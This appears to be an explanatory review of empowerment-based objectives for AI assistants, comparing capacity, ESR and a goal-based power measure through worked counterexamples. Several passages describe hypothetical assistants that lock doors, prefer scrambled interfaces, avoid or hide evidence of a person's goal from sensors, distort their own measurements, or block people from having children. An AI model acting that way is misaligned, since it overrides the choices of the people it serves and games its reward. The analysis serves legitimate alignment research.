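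With working switches, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip any of the seven switches or none. Three steps give $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits of capacity. With working doors, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or enter none. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| Quantity | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
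| Directed information, if the person only tries the door they want | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the room they want | 0% | 100% |

An assistant that maximizes capacity would therefore lock the doors. The same happens in any version of this example with more switches than rooms, and adding switches or steps widens the gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments have this structure, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

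The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 situations. Every situation had eight actions and five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. The situation with the highest capacity also had the highest goal revelation in 58% of the environments. The paper likens this to a coin flip, but picking a situation at random would match only 2% of the time. Capacity was therefore a fairly good guide to goal revelation when the person might want any of the outcomes. It can be a very poor guide when most of what the person controls is irrelevant to them, as the toggle board shows.

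### Switches that nobody wants to press

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend this objection to ESR, but the 9 bits are a capacity, and ESR does not measure capacity. A person who only tries doors never touches the switches, so the switches add nothing to their effective empowerment. Working doors give 2 bits, because the door the person tried can be inferred from the room they end up in, so an ESR assistant would make the doors work.

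This defence fails if the person sometimes presses switches by accident. Suppose some of their actions are random choices from all 12, and the episode continues indefinitely instead of ending after three steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the effective empowerment is:

| Share of actions that are random | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 5% | 1.30 bits | 2.01 bits |
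| 10% | 1.98 bits | 2.02 bits |
| 20% | 2.76 bits | 2.02 bits |

If more than about 10% of the person's actions are random, an ESR assistant would lock the doors. The switches give the person a little influence at every step of the episode, while the doors give influence only until the person enters a room, since nothing they do afterwards changes the state. A longer horizon makes this worse, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold falls to about 1%.

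The defence also fails for the human that Myers and colleagues assume in Theorem 3.1, who is Boltzmann-rational and responds to the assistant's policy. If the doors are locked, no action brings the person closer to their room, so all 12 actions have the same value and the person chooses each equally often, however large $\beta$ is. Working switches then give about 3.5 bits, while working doors still give about 2. The assistant would get more reward by leaving the person with nothing useful to do, because they would then press switches at random.

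A real person who finds every door locked might stop trying, and their influence would fall to zero. An ESR assistant would then do better by opening the doors. Someone else might flip every switch, hoping that one controls a lock, which would increase their measured influence. The block-moving experiment could not have tested these reactions, because the simulated human could only move. However, Song and colleagues saw a similar effect in language-model agents, whose varied but useless actions raised their scores.

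### The scrambled interface

The other counterexample has two goals and an interface that gives the person what they asked for 90% of the time. Otherwise, it fails in the same way regardless of the request. An observer therefore identifies the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing the rest of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

If someone rewires the interface so that each of the two requests produces the other's outcome, the person's success rate drops from 90% to 0. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out the goal 90% of the time, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but the minimum based on success falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

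This objection applies to ESR. If people make the two requests equally often, a request carries 0.9 bits of information about the outcome whichever way the interface is wired. Even if the contrastive networks estimated this perfectly, the assistant would have no reason to prefer the interface that works.

When one request is more common than another, ESR can even favour an interface that sends people where they did not ask to go. Suppose 70% of people ask to go to a bedroom, where they rest and have no further influence. The other 30% ask to go to a workshop, where they have 2 bits of influence at every step. If the interface sends everyone where they ask to go, the request contributes 0.88 bits, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the average total is about 6.3 bits. Swapping the destinations leaves the 0.88 bits unchanged but sends 70% of people to the workshop, which raises the total to about 13.5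 bits.

In the two-goal example, a person who notices the swap can adapt by asking for the opposite of what they want, and again succeed 90% of the time. A confused person might choose requests at random and succeed 45% of the time. The measured influence is 0.9 bits in both cases. It falls only if the person's requests become less varied, for instance because they give up on the interface.

The combined score that Reddy and colleagues use can detect a scrambled interface only if confusion makes people's commands noisier. In their cursor study, an algorithm set the angle of each person's rotated mouse to maximize this score. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or one that reversed every movement, rather than the angles in between, which people find harder to correct for. A reversed mouse is a scrambled interface, but people found it easy to learn.

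The study suggests that scrambling may not matter much when people get immediate feedback. A person can see straight away that a cursor is moving the wrong way. But if an assistant's mistake appears only weeks after the request, the person may never connect the two and so never correct for it.

Success rates can reveal a scrambled interface when influence does not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check based on logs of past interactions:

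$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; \bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

Here $\bar P$ is how often people get what they were pursuing, and $\bar K$ is the average number of possible goals that an interaction satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. With four goals, a 90% success rate and one satisfied goal per interaction, people reveal at least 1.37 bits. If every interaction satisfies exactly one goal but always the wrong one, the minimum is still 0.42 bits. Users of the check therefore need to examine $\bar P$ itself, which requires knowing what people wanted. The researchers recommend the check for monitoring and not as a reward, because rewarding a system based on its own measurement gives it an incentive to distort that measurement.

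### When getting what you want means having fewer options

Achieving some goals reduces a person's influence, even when the assistant understands every request. Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of their approach. In their example, a family has a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that protects the family's options might try to stop them from having the child.

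A long horizon helps if the loss is temporary, as it did when a push briefly blocked the person in the grid. An ESR assistant with a long enough horizon would support a training course that limits someone's options for a while and widens them afterwards. But if a goal permanently reduces the person's influence from 2 bits to 1, it halves the total for any value of $\gamma$.

The person may also have less influence because the assistant has found them something good. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Someone equally likely to accept any of four poor offers has 2 bits of influence over where they will work, while someone who has one excellent offer and is certain to accept it has none.

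An assistant could stop protecting a person's options once the person has committed to something. Du and colleagues needed a rule like this for their hovering Lunar Lander copilot. But to recognize a commitment, the assistant has to infer what the person wants, which ESR was meant to avoid.

### An assistant that avoids knowing the goal

An assistant that controls what it observes may even have a reason to avoid learning the person's goal, because evidence of that goal can predict the person's actions, as the lamps above the two doors did in the earlier example.

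Suppose a shopping list on a table names one of four items, and the person then goes to fetch that item. The assistant earns more reward by not reading the list, even though this makes it harder to help the person.

An assistant can gain at most the information that the hidden object carries about the person's actions, which is 2 bits here. A designer could reduce the incentive by calculating the reward from fixed sensors that the assistant cannot move or cover, but the assistant might still move the list out of the sensors' view.

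### Measuring what the person could achieve

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measuring success gives positive guarantees. They use the measure of individual power from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which is based on how likely the person would be to reach each possible goal if they pursued it. The assistant does not have to know which goal the person has.

For a goal $g$, the person's capability $C(s,g)$ is 1 if the goal already holds in state $s$, and 0 if the episode has ended without it. Otherwise,

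$$C(s,g) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state if the person pursues $g$, and $\gamma_h$ makes slower success count for less. The person's power combines all the goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The parameter $\zeta$ determines how much reliability matters. With $\zeta = 1$, two goals that the person is certain to reach give 1 bit, and so do four goals that the person has a 50% chance each of reaching. Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1 and favour $\zeta = 2$, which still gives 1 bit for the two certain goals but 0 bits for the four uncertain ones.

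This measure gives the right answer in both counterexamples. Ignoring delays, working doors give the person on the toggle board $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. With the doors locked, every capability is zero, and the power falls to minus infinity. With $\zeta = 2$, the normal two-goal interface gives 0.70 bits, and the scrambled one again gives minus infinity. (In the original version of the measure, at least one goal always holds in the current state, so a person's power is never below zero.)

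### What the measure needs to know

To calculate these capabilities, the assistant needs a model of the environment and a model of how the person would behave while pursuing each goal. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham derived algorithms that calculate power from a model of the environment, either by working backwards from the final states or by a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. ESR needs neither model because it learns directly from what the person does.

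A model of the person has benefits. Suppose the person gives or confirms an instruction wrongly 10% of the time, and the delay from asking for confirmation matters little ($\gamma_h = 0.99$). If the assistant obeys immediately, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. Heitzig and Potham say that an assistant using the discounted measure of Myers and colleagues would obey immediately.

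The same model can also lead the assistant to offer too few options. If a Boltzmann-rational person chooses from a menu in which each item fulfils a different goal, the menu size that maximizes their power is about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

where $\beta_h$ is how reliably they choose. With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 6 items if $\beta_h = 2$ and about 54 if $\beta_h = 4$. An assistant that underestimates someone's judgement would therefore withhold options that the person could have used well.

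The list of goals matters even more. The capability measure avoids the toggle-board problem only because the list includes the four rooms and leaves out the switch positions. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham warn that a poorly chosen or manipulated list can distort the measure, for example by including many variations of one goal and few of another. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal to avoid having to choose.

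On the toggle board, this would bring back the original problem. Within three steps, the person can reach 64 arrangements if the switches work (6 bits), but only the four rooms or the hub if the doors work (2.3 bits). An assistant that counted every state would lock the doors. To avoid this, the designer has to specify what is worth wanting in general, but not for each person.

### Would it let people have children?

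Even a good list of goals does not solve the problem that some goals reduce later options. Suppose a person can travel to any of four places or have a child, after which they can travel to only two. Preventing them from having a child would reduce their possible goals from five to four, so an assistant that considered only their present power would let them have one.

Heitzig and Potham also want the assistant to protect the person's future power. The simplest version of their objective for one person sets its three inequality and risk parameters to 1. Each step then adds a penalty of $2^{-I_h}$, and the assistant minimizes the discounted total. Suppose the person can reach every available goal with certainty. If the assistant prevents the person from having the child, the penalty is 0.25 per step. If it doesn't, the penalty is 0.20 per step until the person has the child and 0.50 per step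 afterwards.

With a discount factor of 0.9 for the assistant, the objective favors blocking if the person has more than about a 2% chance per step of having a child. The more likely the person is to want a child, the stronger the assistant's reason to prevent it. The same applies to the means of self-harm. Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to provide them only if it believes the person will most probably not use them. Giving future power less weight would make the assistant more willing to allow both.
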